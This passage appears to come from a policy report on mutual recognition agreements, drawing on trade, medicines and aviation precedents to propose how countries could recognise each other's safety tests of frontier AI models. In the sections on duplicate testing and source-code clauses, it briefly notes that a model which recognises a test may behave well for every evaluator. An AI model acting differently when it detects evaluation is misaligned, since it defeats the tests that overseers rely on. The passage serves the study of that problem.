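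A rule on which models to test could come next, and fixed limits on dangerous abilities last. Until institutes can get similar results when they test the same model, a government could dispute almost any finding that a developer in its country had crossed a limit.

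## Mutual recognition in goods, medicines and aviation

Even when laboratories in two countries get the same result from testing the same kettle, each government can insist on its own test unless the two have agreed on mutual recognition. The several forms of mutual recognition differ in how far a government has to trust people it does not control.

### From trusting a laboratory to trusting a legal system

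In the least demanding form of mutual recognition, a country keeps its own rules but accepts a foreign laboratory's tests of whether products meet them. For a kettle, for example, the importing country only has to trust that a particular laboratory can measure the temperature of the handle and will report it honestly. The EU's agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia mostly work this way.

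Checking laboratories one at a time is slow, so B may rely on a shared accreditation system. Under a global arrangement that began in 2001, accreditation bodies evaluate one another and treat laboratories accredited by other members as equivalent to those they accredit themselves. B then has to trust that a foreign accreditor examined a laboratory properly, including its record in proficiency tests. One lax accreditor can let poor results into every country that relies on the system. The arrangement binds accreditors, not governments, so a regulator can ignore it.

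Equivalence requires more trust, because regulators cannot tell from a laboratory report whether A's cut-off switch prevents as many fires as B's fuse. Lang finds that food safety regulators lack agreed and reliable methods for judging equivalence. They also have trouble keeping a judgement up to date when one side changes its rules.

The most demanding form of mutual recognition is to accept whatever is lawful in the other country. The European Court of Justice made this the starting point for trade in goods between member states in 1979. A German importer wanted to sell Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15–20% alcohol, but German law required at least 25% for such drinks. The German government argued, among other things, that weak spirits would get people used to alcohol. The court rejected this argument and held that Germany had to admit a drink lawfully made and sold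 in France unless it had a strong enough reason, such as protecting health, to keep it out.

This principle has never been enough by itself, even in the EU. Mattoo, an economist at the World Bank, notes that it does not work well when countries have very different standards. The EU therefore also set common health and safety requirements for most regulated products. An approved body in any member state can certify that a product meets them, and the other members must accept the certificate. Nicolaidis and Shaffer add in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (2005) that the European Commission and the Court can enforce this, while no institution can do so between, for example, the EU and the United States. When the Commission proposed in 2004 to let most service companies operate across the EU under their home country's rules, opponents across the political spectrum saw the proposal as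 a threat to the social order of host countries.

### What the WTO asks of its members

Three provisions of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* deal with recognition, and all three leave the importing country in charge.

Article 2.7 requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's different rule as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that it adequately fulfils the objectives of their own rule. A government can consider the foreign rule, reject it and still meet this duty.

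Article 6.1 requires members to accept foreign test results and certificates "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives the same assurance. They may first ask for consultations about whether the foreign laboratories are competent, and they may accept results only from laboratories that the exporting government has designated. They must take a laboratory's proper accreditation into account. A government would probably breach this article if it refused even to look at foreign evidence, but its decision would be hard to challenge if it had considered the evidence and remained unconvinced.

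Article 6.3 is weaker still. It encourages members "to be willing to enter into negotiations" for MRAs when another member asks, but doesn't require them to negotiate.

The drafters had good reason to be cautious, because a government forced to accept foreign tests it distrusted would lose control over safety. But because of their caution, any firm duty to recognise test results has to come from a separate agreement.

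### How an MRA works

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* (1998) has the usual structure, with a general part that applies to all sectors and six annexes for particular ones.

The agreement covers only conformity assessment, so an American laboratory tests a radio bound for Europe against European rules. Each annex lists the laws, products and procedures it covers.

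Next, each side designates the laboratories it considers competent. NIST, the US standards agency, was responsible for designating most American laboratories. The other side normally has 60 days to confirm or oppose a laboratory, and it needs documented evidence to oppose one. The designating authority must then audit its laboratories regularly. Officials from the other side can take part in these audits only if both governments agree.

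Most sectors then have a trial period to build confidence. It lasted 24 months for telecoms equipment and 18 months for recreational boats. During the telecoms trial, regulators had to accept and evaluate the other side's test reports, tell applicants exactly what was missing, and decide within six weeks. This let regulators find weak laboratories before having to rely on them fully.

A joint committee runs the agreement. Each side has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so either side can block the addition of a new laboratory. Either side can also seek to suspend a laboratory already on the list. If committee discussions don't resolve the complaint within about 20 days, the suspension goes ahead at the complaining side's request and lasts until both sides agree on what to do. The side with doubts therefore gets its way in both cases, which probably made the agreement easier for regulators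 to accept.

The safeguard clause goes further by letting a regulator immediately recall a product or ban its import, even if the product is certified, when it finds that the product may endanger people or breaks the regulator's rules. The regulator then has 15 days to tell the other side and explain why.

Finally, either side can suspend its obligations for a whole sector. The permitted grounds are mostly commercial, such as losing access to the other side's market because that side has not kept its promises. The other ground is that the partner no longer has authorities able to carry out the agreement. Poor testing by one laboratory would normally lead to action against that laboratory or its products.

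### Six sectors with the same treaty

The two sides signed the agreement in May 1998. Its six annexes share a legal framework but had very different results, which makes them a useful comparison.

| Sector | American regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | In operation |
| Electromagnetic interference | FCC | In operation |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | In operation |
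| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Stalled; the EU was preparing to withdraw by 2002 |
| Medicine factories | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Stalled, then renegotiated; in operation since 2017 |
| Medical devices | FDA | Never in operation |

Nicolaidis and Shaffer give much of the credit for mutual recognition in telecoms to companies on both sides of the Atlantic, which wanted it. The companies also hoped that recognition would help them get the FCC to simplify its domestic rules. Until 1998 only the FCC could certify new telecoms equipment. It then began to let private laboratories do so, and once it trusted private American laboratories, trusting European ones was a smaller step. The Europeans worried that the United States had no coordinated system for checking its laboratories, so NIST set up a programme to provide one.

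For boats, the annex accepted any body the EU had approved under its own boat law as meeting American requirements, so the Coast Guard did not have to examine each one.

OSHA kept much more control over electrical goods. Each European laboratory had to submit a complete assessment under OSHA's own procedures, and after the trial period OSHA normally had 120 business days to respond. Few people in the United States wanted OSHA to move faster. American manufacturers could already sell most electrical goods in Europe without an outside test, so the annex gave them little, and it would have helped their European competitors, who did need an outside test to sell in the United States. Laboratories that OSHA had already approved did not want new competition. A trade association of about 450 American electrical manufacturers initially opposed the annex.

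The negotiators had tried to prevent this by linking sectors. Telecoms recognition was not supposed to begin until OSHA had accepted a representative number of European laboratories. But telecoms recognition went ahead anyway, while recognition for electrical safety remained stalled.

The account of OSHA's motives comes partly from a Commission official, who had an interest in blaming the Americans. But the FDA was reluctant too, for similar reasons. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe trade officials pushing for a deal while both agencies obstructed it wherever they thought it might compromise their mission. ACUS (2011), a draft report for the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, gives other reasons for hesitation, including a lack of legal authority, scarce resources, and high risks for uncertain rewards. If a foreign inspector misses a contaminated medicine, the FDA takes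 the blame, while exporters get most of the benefit from the agreement.

Consumer groups also resisted. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from an alliance of American and European groups, called the medical devices annex unacceptable because it moved a regulator's duties to private companies in another country. It also warned that an MRA could make standards harder to improve, since each side's procedures become tied to the other's. The treaty partly answers this warning by letting each side choose its own level of protection. The objection to private companies is stronger, because European governments do leave the assessment of many devices to private bodies that manufacturers pay.

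### Medicine factories: five years of audits

The original medicines annex gave regulators three years to decide whether they could rely on each other's factory inspections. The three years ended in 2001 without a working system, and for more than a decade both sides kept sending inspectors across the Atlantic to factories that the local authority had already inspected.

In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clear legal authority to rely on inspections by foreign governments that it judged capable. In 2014 the FDA began to observe an audit programme that European regulators already ran among themselves, in which inspectors from two countries examine the inspectorate of a third. The first audit it observed was of Sweden's inspectorate, by a team from Britain and Norway, and by March 2017 it had observed 14. It also studied each country's laws, inspection reports and conflict-of-interest rules.

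The FDA had to find that an inspectorate could inspect to American requirements, even if it worked differently. The two sides agreed on a new annex in January 2017. That November, the FDA began relying on eight European countries, including France, Italy and Britain. It added the other EU members as it finished assessing them, ending with Slovakia in July 2019. Meanwhile, the European Commission had assessed the FDA. The process took about five years from the first audit and 21 years from the original treaty.

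Admitting countries in stages was sensible, because if the FDA had needed to approve every EU member before relying on any, the weakest inspectorate would have held up the rest for almost two years. European governments accepted staged admission even though it publicly ranked them for a while.

The annex covers only factory inspections, and each side still decides for itself whether a drug is safe and effective. It initially left out vaccines and products made from blood plasma, and it did not cover most veterinary medicines until 2023 or later. Either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it sees a reason to. But because inspectors no longer repeat a colleague's visit to a factory in Ireland or New Jersey, they can go to factories elsewhere that nobody has checked recently.

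### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other to judge something much larger, the safety of a whole aircraft design. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies the design. Other authorities then validate it by examining selected features, such as new technology or points on which their rules differ, and accepting the home authority's findings on the rest. Fully reviewing every foreign airliner would take each authority years and a large staff of engineers.

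The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month. MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

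Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA, which had relied heavily on Boeing employees authorised to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA received information about it in fragments. In 2019, experts from nine foreign authorities, NASA and the FAA itself reviewed the certification and concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Other countries had therefore accepted a certificate that implied more scrutiny of MCAS than the FAA had given it.

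Recognition did not stop other countries from grounding the Boeing 737 MAX once they saw the danger. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. EASA followed on 12 March, and the FAA, the home regulator, on 13 March. If the other authorities had had to wait for the FAA, the MAX would have flown for longer.

EASA then set its own conditions for the aircraft's return. It would approve Boeing's changes itself rather than leave this to the FAA, and would review the design more broadly. It also wanted a sufficient understanding of the accidents and proper training for pilots. EASA's own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later with some differences, such as explicitly allowing pilots to silence a false stall warning that had distracted both crews. Chinese airlines did not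 resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

The independent review was expensive, and few authorities have enough engineers to attempt one. EASA and the FAA still validate each other's certificates, although EASA said it would look more closely at Boeing's later designs. The case is a strong argument against accepting a home regulator's conclusion without knowing how much of the work that regulator did itself. It is weaker evidence against recognition in general, since regulators had relied on one another for decades while flying became much safer.

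### Effects on trade, and who is left out

Economists have mostly asked whether recognition increases trade. For *Regionalism in standards*, Chen and Mattoo (2008) built a dataset of harmonisation measures and MRAs among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001, including all OECD members and 14 large developing exporters. They matched each measure to the industries it affected and compared trade between pairs of countries over time, controlling for other influences.

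Mutual recognition agreements increased trade between their members, and usually with the rest of the world too. But agreements with restrictive rules of origin, which limit recognition to goods made in the member countries, increased trade among members at the expense of outsiders, and developing countries lost most.

To see why, suppose a safety test costs €20,000 in country A and another €20,000 in country B. Before an MRA, every kettle maker pays €40,000 to sell in both countries. Afterwards, a maker in A pays €20,000. If rules of origin exclude a maker in country C, it still pays €40,000, which is now twice what its competitor in A pays. According to Mattoo, the EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand had such rules, while those with the United States and Canada did not.

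Chen and Mattoo found that harmonisation increased trade within the region and exports to it from excluded rich countries, but reduced exports to it from excluded developing countries. Firms in developing countries probably find a stricter common standard more expensive to meet. Orefice and Piermartini also compared harmonisation with mutual recognition, using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They found that both increase trade and that mutual recognition has the larger effect, which they attribute to the recognition of tests and certificates.

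Cause and effect are hard to separate because governments tend to sign MRAs where trade is already growing and exporters are asking for them. Orefice and Piermartini report that their results hold after correcting for this. The two studies also agree on the direction of the effect, but neither can show that a country with weak regulators would get the same benefit.

Mutual recognition agreements often exclude developing countries. Nicolaidis and Shaffer attribute this to rich countries' distrust of developing countries' regulators. The distrust may be justified in some cases, but a country without an agreement has few chances to overcome it by showing that its laboratories are reliable.

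All these estimates measure trade, not safety. A rise in trade could even reflect weaker protection, since Mattoo points out that accepting each other's standards works like a reduction in standards. This concern applies less to agreements like the 1998 one, under which the importing country's rules still apply.

In a 2001 study of harmonisation, Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh compared effects on trade and safety. They estimated that stricter EU limits on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts by up to $670 million. They put the health benefit at about 1.4 fewer deaths a year per billion people. Estimates of how mutual recognition agreements affect accidents or illness would be more useful to a safety regulator than trade figures, but they are much harder to make because serious failures are rare and have many causes.

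### What the successes had in common

Recognition worked where regulators had the legal power and a reason to take part. The FCC was already opening certification to private laboratories, and the FDA made progress once Congress had given it clear authority. Pressure from trade officials alone did not persuade OSHA. Both sides also stood to gain, either through market access for exporters or time saved for inspectors.

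The successful agreements between the EU and the United States started with fairly narrow tasks, such as testing a radio or inspecting a factory, and left each side to set its own rules. Accepting any product that can lawfully be sold in another country has worked mainly inside the EU, where common safety requirements and a court support this.

Regulators also needed to know how their partners worked, and to keep checking. The FDA observed audits of European inspectorates before relying on them. With the 737 MAX, foreign authorities knew the FAA well, but they did not know how little it understood about one critical system. They needed to know who had examined that system, because the FAA's past reliability was not enough to go on.

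Finally, a country that relies on foreign test results has to be able to act without its partner's permission. The 1998 safeguard clause provides the legal power, and EASA's review of the MAX shows the expertise needed to use it well. A regulator that lets its own experts go because a foreign regulator does the testing can still ban a product, but it will struggle to judge when to ban it or allow it back.

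## Recognising another country's tests of a frontier model

No current agreement obliges a government to accept another country's tests of a frontier model. Negotiators who wanted such a duty would have to decide what a government must accept: the raw results of a test, the competence of the institute that ran it, an audit that the developer arranged, or a decision that the model may go on the market. The table ranks these options from most to least feasible.

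| What a country accepts | What it has to trust | Feasibility in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | That the settings, scores and logs are accurate and complete | Feasible now, if the developer agrees to the sharing |
| An institute's competence | That the institute stays skilled and independent | Possible for some institutes and some tests, after audits |
| A company's audit | That an auditor chosen by the developer will report bad news | Difficult until governments accredit auditors |
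| A release decision | The other country's limits, laws and motives | Unrealistic, since few governments make such decisions |

### From raw results to release decisions

If Britain reports that a model solved 14 of 20 hacking tasks with certain tools and a certain computing budget, Canada can still decide for itself whether 14 is too many. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* proposed a version of this, in which a developer could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. The idea is sensible, though Scale AI had a commercial interest in it because it would provide the testing.

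However, governments can only share results they have. Uplift tests, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help, probably provide the most direct evidence on biological misuse. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found uplift testing in only two of the documents it surveyed, the EU's Code of Practice and a 2024 description of the British institute's approach.

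Accepting an institute's competence saves more work, because the other country no longer has to study every log. But that country must trust the institute to report what it finds, and the American institute would currently struggle to earn that trust. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told AP that a White House office had recently asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the institute more money. A foreign regulator would at least want to know who can edit a report before it goes abroad.

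There is also little recent evidence of how well the institutes test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that the Network had published no joint exercise after the one on agents in July 2025. Countries should recognise an institute only for particular kinds of test, because one that is good at testing a model's hacking ability may know much less about chemistry.

Audits commissioned by developers can go deeper than most government tests. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on the evaluation. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Before relying on their findings,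 another country would need some assurance that the auditors are competent and free to criticise their client. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and Singapore has proposed an accreditation scheme for the longer term, but none of these countries is home to a leading developer.

Accepting another country's release decision would mean accepting its view of how much danger is tolerable. The United States also makes no formal release decision that another country could accept. In his June 2026 order on AI, Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

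American officials influence releases informally instead. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Another government could hardly recognise a private request without knowing the reasons for it.

### Article 39 of the EU's AI Act

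The EU's AI Act explicitly allows for mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) on AI. Under the Act, a "notified body" is an organisation that a member state has approved to check certain AI systems before they go on sale. *Article 39* allows the EU to authorise a foreign organisation to do a notified body's work if the EU has an agreement with the organisation's home country and the organisation either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance".

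The European Commission's *Recital 127* goes further than the article by calling on the Commission to actively pursue MRAs with other countries, in line with the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement. It is also slightly stricter, because it calls for foreign bodies to meet the Act's own requirements and does not mention equivalence. Recitals explain a law's purpose but cannot override its articles, so the article's looser wording should prevail.

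Neither provision covers frontier models as such. Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. *Article 39*, a page on an independent website about the Act, also gives the Act's definition of conformity assessment, which refers only to the requirements for those systems. General-purpose models have their own chapter, under which the Commission supervises developers and notified bodies have no role.

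Even for high-risk systems, Article 39 matters only where the Act requires an outside assessor. In most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The demands on an assessor also depend on the procedure. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines this link in detail. If a company built GPT-6 Astra into a medical device, a foreign body might one day assess the device under Article 39. That body would check whether the device was safe for patients, and would have no reason to check whether the model could attack a power grid.

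An agreement between the EU and Britain on frontier models would therefore need a separate basis. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the EU's AI Office and the British institute, sets out several options, including researching risk thresholds together and aligning methods so that each side recognises the other's measurements of risk. The second option is fairly modest, since each side could still set its own limits. But the paper advises against sharing sensitive risks or proprietary information found in monitoring. That makes sense for security, but a sceptical regulator would lose much of the evidence it needs to trust the result.

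### One test or two

Suppose a safety evaluation misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, so 20 of every 100 dangerous models pass. If a second country runs an independent and equally good test, it catches 16 of those 20, and only 4 pass both. If the second country instead recognises the first test and drops its own, all 20 pass, which is five times as many.

This assumes that the second test is no more likely to miss a dangerous model that the first has missed. But two institutes that use the same questions, software and budget will often miss the same models. Let q be the chance that the second test misses a dangerous model that the first has missed. Both tests then miss a dangerous model with probability 0.2 × q, and dropping the second test multiplies the miss rate by 1/q.

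| Chance that the second test repeats the first one's miss (q) | Miss rate with both tests | Effect of dropping the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% | 5 times as many misses |
| 40% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 12% | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 16% | 1.25 times |
| 100% (identical errors) | 20% | No change |

Nobody has measured q for frontier models, but some causes of shared error are easy to identify. In July 2026 the British institute warned that tests with small computing budgets can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Two institutes that stop at the same low budget will both miss abilities that appear only above it. Using the same test can also cause shared error, because a model that recognises the test may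 behave well for every institute that runs it.

Common test methods make results easier to compare, but they also make a second test less useful. In the Network's 2024 pilot, the gap between the American and British reading scores complicated measurement, but it also showed that one team had drawn out an ability that the other had underestimated. Institutes should probably use the same report format and grading method, but try to draw out dangerous abilities in different ways.

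*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that evaluations can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If logs show a model breaking into a test network, other countries have little need to repeat the test before they act. They have more reason to doubt a test that found no dangerous ability.

Second tests also produce false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models and either country can delay a release, two independent tests delay about 19% of safe models, compared with 10% for one test. Second tests also cost money. Suppose the second country tests 1,000 models at $1 million each, and 50 of them are dangerous. If the first test misses 10 of the 50, an independent second test catches 8 of those, at $125 million per catch. If the second test instead misses 80% of the dangerous models that the first missed, it catches only 2,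 at $500 million per catch. Either amount might be reasonable to prevent the release of a model that helps people build biological weapons, but not one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

Duplicated testing is mostly waste when the second institute runs the same public questions with the same software. It could find most of the mistakes that repeating the tests would reveal, with less work, by reading the first institute's logs. This repetition also burdens small developers most, and *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI website, argues that standardised evaluation could lower barriers for new companies.

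A second test is most valuable when the possible harm is severe, the first test found no problems, and the second team uses its own methods. It is also valuable if the first tester's government wants the model released or the developer plans to publish the weights.

Institutes could reduce the cost by specialising. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that one might concentrate on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, while another studies how models could help people build biological weapons. This would be more efficient than spreading each institute's small budget over every risk. But if only one institute can test for biological misuse, no other country can catch a dangerous model that it misses. Specialisation is therefore safer for developing new tests than for running them, at least where a miss could be catastrophic.

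### Access to the model

A right to run a second test is of little use without access to the model before release. The American institute began to secure this access in August 2024 through non-binding agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on the feedback it gave the two companies. By May 2026 the institute had renegotiated those agreements and signed three more.

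NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can see what the models themselves can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. When the agreements were announced, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. This is better access than most governments could expect to get, although companies give it voluntarily.

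Classified tests are a poor basis for recognition, because other countries may be unable to see how they work. Trump's June order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the three agencies also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Close allies might learn the details in confidence, but other countries would learn very little from an American statement that a model fell below the threshold.

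Under the order, companies would also show covered models to the US government before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI.

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had withheld its newest version of Mythos from AISI, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave no explanation. A British official then confirmed that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI pending an American review, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had held back Mythos because of this request, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK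 access to new AI models for safety tests*.

The Trump administration had reversed its position by 11 October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) calls this a softer stance on international safety work. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan confirmed the change the next day and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked.

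The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but a frontier model typically leads for about seven. Britain is a close ally and has the best-funded institute of its kind, so neither money nor expertise would have prevented it. Washington made and withdrew the request informally, and could make it again. If Britain had by then stopped doing its own tests because it recognised American ones, the White House would have even less reason to take its objections seriously.

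### Source code clauses

Some trade agreements bar governments from demanding access to a developer's source code. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) contains such a ban, which also covers algorithms expressed in the code. Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Britain, Canada and Japan, contains a similar ban but does not mention algorithms.

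The USMCA's exception for specific investigations applies to regulators and courts, which must protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. A country that relies on private auditors might therefore have to send its demands through an official body. The CPTPP article has no such exception for regulators, but it covers only mass-market software that isn't used for critical infrastructure. Both treaties also have broader exceptions, including one for essential security. In Meltzer's view, such exceptions leave governments room to pursue legitimate aims such as consumer protection and privacy.

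Supporters of the clauses want to stop governments from using safety reviews to extract trade secrets and pass them to local competitors. Critics, including consumer organisations, reply that an auditor may need to look inside a system to find a fault, and that a company should not be able to use a trade agreement to refuse access. In October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for source code rules in WTO negotiations, saying it wanted to leave room for debate at home about regulating technology companies.

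The source-code clauses are probably a smaller obstacle for frontier models than the argument about them suggests, because most tests of dangerous abilities don't involve reading any code. Voluntary arrangements, such as OpenAI's with its four evaluators, don't breach the clauses. The CPTPP protects only software owned by someone from a member country, and the United States is not a member, so it would not stop Britain from demanding an American developer's code.

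The clauses could matter more for tests that look inside a model, such as the 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed the signals linked to recognising a test. It is still an open question whether weights count as source code. Negotiators could avoid it by stating in an AI agreement that a listed institute may evaluate models, and by including rules to keep the material secret.

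### A possible recognition clause

A workable clause for countries A and B could be short:

1. Each country accepts the results of listed tests, run by a listed institute on a named version of a model, as evidence for its own decisions. Each decides for itself whether to allow the model on its market.
2. The institute that ran the test gives the other institute its complete logs and states the settings, safeguards and computing budget. It also says which parts of the work the developer did.
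3. Either country may test the model again by its own methods. The developer's home state will not prevent or delay access, and the second institute gets the same version and the same reduced safeguards as the first.
4. A result expires after six months. It expires sooner if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools, raises its maximum reasoning effort or weakens a safeguard on which the result depended.

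An agreement could limit recognition to raw results from institutes that both countries consider competent. Negotiators could start with cyber tests, where success is fairly easy to verify from the logs, and add other tests as institutes show that they can run them well. The other country should accept a finding of danger immediately, but it should normally run its own test when a test for a severe risk finds no danger.

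If A shared its evidence, B could see how much work went into a result. Foreign regulators lacked this information about the 737 MAX. Some material, such as questions about biological weapons, is too sensitive to send abroad even in confidence, but B's experts could read it at A's institute.

For severe risks, occasional retests are not enough. If B retests a quarter of the models that A has tested, and its tests are independent of A's, the overall miss rate falls only from 20% to 16%. Occasional retests would still give A's institute a reason to be careful, because it would not know which results B would check.

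The home state's promise in the third paragraph is deliberately narrow. The US government has no general power to make a company hand over a model, but it can refrain from forbidding this. If a developer still refused, B could decline to recognise any result for that model and treat the model as untested. A developer that wants customers in B would then have a reason to cooperate.

The six-month limit is a guess, but some limit is necessary even for a model that never changes, because evaluators and people who want to misuse the model both learn better ways to draw out its abilities over time.

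The United States currently has little reason to sign a recognition agreement, since it already has the access to models that other countries want. Britain and Canada could start by recognising each other's tests, as their renewed partnership includes plans for compatible standards. They would avoid some duplicate testing of American models if the developers let them share the results, but they would have no guarantee of access to the next model.

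## Detecting violations through reports, peer review and inspection

Even if country B has a right to see country A's complete test logs, it needs a way to find out whether A has left something out. Countries have more reason to cheat when they are unlikely to be caught, so negotiators have to decide who will look for violations and what they may examine. Existing regimes in trade, finance, aviation and nuclear energy use methods that range from asking questions in a meeting to sending inspectors who take samples.

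### Questions in a committee

Under the TBT Agreement, a government must notify other WTO members if it plans a product rule that departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade. A member that objects can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee, which normally meets three times a year. If country B plans to require a fuse in every kettle, country A can ask what evidence B has and why the cut-off switch in A's kettles isn't good enough. B has to answer in front of the other members, and A can ask again at the next meeting. *Communitizing Transnational Regulatory Concerns* describes this as peer review that works more by discussion than by coercion.

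The committee discussed 201 concerns in the period covered by a November 2025 WTO report. Eleven were persistent, which seems to mean members had discussed them at least 16 times. At three meetings a year, 16 discussions would take about five years.

The number of concerns that members resolve is harder to establish. In the WTO's separate committee on food safety and animal and plant health, members discussed 80 concerns in 2024 and reported 41 as resolved, according to Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025). One concern, about import restrictions over mad cow disease, has come up 53 times since 2004. Across all trade in goods, members have reported nearly half of the concerns raised since 1995 as partly or fully resolved, according to Global Trade Magazine. These counts depend on governments reporting back, and a concern may leave the agenda because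 the exporter gave up.

The process still produces useful information. *The role of WTO committees through the lens of specific trade concerns* (Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini, 2020) analysed 555 concerns from 1995 to 2018 and found that members used them to get information missing from the notifications, monitor one another and settle problems without litigation. The study came from the WTO itself, but its findings are plausible because most concerns never become formal disputes.

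A similar committee for frontier AI would be cheap, and the Network could host it. However, the TBT Committee relies on exporters, who notice when a strict foreign rule reduces their sales and complain to their governments. Lenient testing of a frontier model affects few people until the model causes harm, and rival developers, who might want to complain, can't see the tests. Members would therefore have to notify the committee of their test results and release limits as well as their rules. The committee would also need to meet more often than every four months, since two or three new models could take the lead in that time.

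### Peer review of money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Together with its regional partners, it reviews more than 200 countries and territories.

In a mutual evaluation, the country under review first sends in its laws, its statistics and an account of its risks. A small team of officials from other countries, including financial supervisors, lawyers and police, studies this material. The team then spends about two weeks in the country, questioning officials and banks. It writes a report, the country comments on it, and the FATF's members discuss, adopt and publish it. The FATF can also put countries with serious weaknesses on a public list.

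The report has two sets of grades, one for whether the country's laws meet each of the FATF's 40 recommendations and one for 11 outcomes, such as whether the country investigates and convicts money launderers. The FATF added the outcome grades in 2013 because countries could pass the right laws and then hardly use them. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that nearly all still had low or moderate grades for preventing money laundering in practice.

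Reviewers under an AI agreement would need to grade both a country's formal arrangements and its results, because a country could have a testing institute, a good written method and a law requiring evaluations, and still miss dangerous abilities. They could grade results by checking how the institute did in proficiency tests, or by re-examining a few of its old evaluations.

Mutual evaluation can fail in several ways. Countries prepare for the visit, and reviewers may go easy on a country that will later help to review theirs. The reviews are also slow, with years between them. In frontier AI, few governments have people who could judge another institute's work, and those people are already busy testing models.

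### Audits of aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited its members' aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors do not inspect individual aircraft, but check whether each regulator has the necessary legal powers, enough trained inspectors and a record of fixing the problems it finds.

The auditors assess a country on several hundred questions, and its score is the percentage of relevant questions on which they find it satisfactory. The country must then submit a plan to correct the problems they found. If the auditors find that its regulator is letting an airline or airport operate below minimum international standards, and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" and tell all its members.

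The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot fine a country or ground its aircraft, so its audits rely heavily on publicity. ICAO at first kept the full results confidential. In 2006 governments agreed that, from 2008, ICAO would publicly name any country that still refused to let its audit results be released.

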